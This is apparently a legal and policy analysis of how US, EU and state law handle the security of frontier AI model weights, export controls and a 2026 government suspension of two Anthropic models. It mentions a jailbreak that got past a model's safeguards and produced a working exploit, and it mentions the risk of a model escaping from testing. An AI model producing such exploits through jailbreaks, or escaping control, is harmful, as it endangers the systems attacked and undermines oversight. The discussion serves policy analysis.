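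SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists exfiltration of a model's weights among these incidents, but it counts under the law only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy agency stole Mythos and used it secretly for a year without killing or injuring anyone, Anthropic would have no duty under this provision to tell California. The EU's five-day rule is much better because it applies even if nobody has been hurt.

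New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version closely follows California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that developers' frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally.

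New York's main addition is a regulator that can write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks' cybersecurity, so it has more relevant experience than most agencies. It could, for example, ask developers to explain how they check their hosts.

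### Export controls on weights

US export law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the control list for the first time. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those whose weights anyone could download.

The rule had little effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reported that the formal repeal came only in November 2026. The repeal presumably also removed the entry for weights. Other parts of export law, such as the bans on supplying sanctioned countries and blacklisted companies, probably still apply to weights.

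A new export rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as covering chips and servers, not models. Under the rule, data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This would make it harder for a Chinese company that had stolen Mythos to rent machines abroad to run it, though the company could still use chips it already had.

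### Can using a model count as an export?

Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national there, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably count as an export, because the weights are the technology, but it is much more doubtful that giving the engineer a login would. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law requires a "release" of the technology, and that a Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. BIS also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated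 remote use of cloud software as outside export law.

The Commerce Department has two plausible replies. It could argue that access to a model amounts to release, because distillation lets a user extract much of the model's ability. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that people can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the law doesn't treat showing someone the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology. A working exploit might qualify if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled cyberweapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it doesn't easily justify banning a foreign employee from asking Fable to summarize a contract.

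In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill doesn't appear to have become law. Existing export controls probably don't cover remote use, since the House passed a bill to add it.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

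Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department regularly uses such letters to block sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers. But it had never used one against every foreigner. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The military intelligence rule is an odd basis for barring people from countries such as Canada.

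The government's reasons came out gradually. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its hosts, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a usable cyberweapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

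The White House had also lost confidence in how Anthropic chose its partners. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the White House had ordered Anthropic a few days earlier to cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, over alleged ties to China. SK Telecom had just joined Glasswing. A source familiar with Anthropic's internal affairs told the Washington Post that Anthropic had revoked access as soon as it discovered the problem, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

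Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling a model for this would halt almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by law. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models also found them, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

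Anthropic's evidence about the jailbreak is convincing, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. Centre Law Group's essay *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the government's speed, arguing that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop it first and settle the technical questions later. That argument would justify a pause of a few days to check, but the ban on Fable lasted 18 days. The concern about SK Telecom was more serious, because partners get Mythos with fewer safeguards. The government could have addressed that concern by removing SK Telecom, which it had already done.

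### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its other partners, including those abroad. It doesn't appear to have announced when the last of them regained access.

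Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to report security risks and malicious use to the government and to give officials earlier access to new models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

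No court decided whether the directive was lawful, so the government can issue a similar one again. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose early partners. The system is less voluntary than it sounds, since Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to use if they don't take part.

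### What this means for partners with foreign staff

Suppose a bank in New York has a Mythos team that includes a French citizen on a work visa and a Brazilian with permanent residence. Under the June directive, the French employee would have needed a licence, but the Brazilian would not. If the bank was on the list of 26 June, the French employee could return to work with Mythos. The exemption covered the listed organizations and "their foreign national employees" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It did not mention contractors, so a bank that used a foreign consultant would have needed legal advice.

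These controls are no longer in force, but partners should prepare for their return. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates can reach a restricted model, including through other software. Checking logins may not be enough, because a programmer in Poland might use a coding tool that sends some requests to Mythos without showing which model answered. A partner could give each tool its own key and keep a list of the tool's users, so that it can cut off some users without stopping all its work. This would also help it investigate a stolen key.

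Restrictions based on nationality do little to protect the weights. They would not stop an American insider. BIS's 2016 explanation also suggests that giving a foreign technician access to the weights would not be an export if the technician never read them. Controls on the weights could even weaken security. As Rozenshtein points out, they would mainly affect a lab's foreign employees, who may include the people best able to fix a problem.

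### Trade secrets, contracts and liability

US trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of a closed model almost certainly qualify. The owner can sue anyone who steals them or knowingly uses a stolen copy, and can ask a court to order their return. Stealing trade secrets is also a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government.

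These laws are of limited use after a theft. A court can't order an unknown person to delete a file, and a foreign intelligence agency would ignore the order. Trade-secret law is even harder to apply to distillation, because studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works is generally legal. This is one reason labs forbid distillation in their contracts. The law is less settled on whether opening fake accounts to distill a model makes the distillation illegal.

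Trade-secret law also does little about carelessness. If a water company loses its API key and a thief uses it to attack a hospital, the water company hasn't stolen anything. It could still be liable in two ways:

- **To the lab, under its contract.** The lab could close the account and perhaps claim damages. Under OpenAI's uncapped liability clause, the bill could be very large.
- **To the hospital, for negligence.** The hospital would have to show that the water company owed it a duty of care and that the lost key led to the attack. Courts are often reluctant to hold one victim of a crime responsible for what the criminal did next. It would help the hospital if the water company had promised the lab to use safer logins and hadn't done so.

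If a host loses a copy of the weights, the lab's claim would again depend mostly on the contract. The contracts between Anthropic and its hosts aren't public. Cloud companies' standard terms usually cap their liability, often at an amount based on what the customer paid, which would be far less than the cost of losing Mythos. Anthropic may have negotiated better terms, but even a generous contract would compensate only Anthropic. People whose hospitals or banks were attacked would have to sue separately and prove that the attacker had used the stolen model.

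### The proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably not require minimum security for weights. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That could delay giving partners access, depending on how the law defines "release", but a thief can steal the weights as soon as training ends. To protect them, the regulator would also have to check the developer's security before or during training.

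The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This could help more than the other two if the evaluators could inspect security, including at the hosts. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule fits the case of a model escaping from a test better than the case of a thief deliberately using a stolen one. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which means mid-2028 at the earliest.

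### Which duties reach a host or partner directly?

| Duty | Developer | Host | Ordinary partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights secure | EU law; its own published framework in California | Mostly the developer's contract | None, as it has no copy |
| Report a theft of the weights | EU law; California only after death or injury | Mostly the developer's contract | None |
| Protect logins and keys | Its own policies | The developer's contract | The developer's contract |
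| Get a licence for controlled exports | Export law | Export law | Export law |

The legal gap is widest for companies that host the model, because they hold its weights. California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover only its own models. Google therefore has to publish how it protects Gemini's weights, but not how it protects the copy of Claude that it almost certainly holds. The EU AI Act likewise makes Anthropic responsible for Claude wherever it runs, and leaves it to Anthropic to pass that duty on to hosts.

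General cybersecurity law fills part of the gap. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and to give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. It doesn't mention AI weights, though the theft of Claude's weights from a European data centre might well count as a significant incident. Many partners, such as banks and power companies, have similar duties for their own systems.

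Relying on contracts for the rest is reasonable for ordinary partners, since the lab can cut off their access, but it is a poor arrangement for hosts. Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for computing power, and both have invested in it, so it may hesitate to be strict with them. The public can't read or enforce the contracts. A short law could fix much of this by requiring anyone who stores the weights of a dangerous model to meet a security standard and to report a suspected theft to both the developer and the government.
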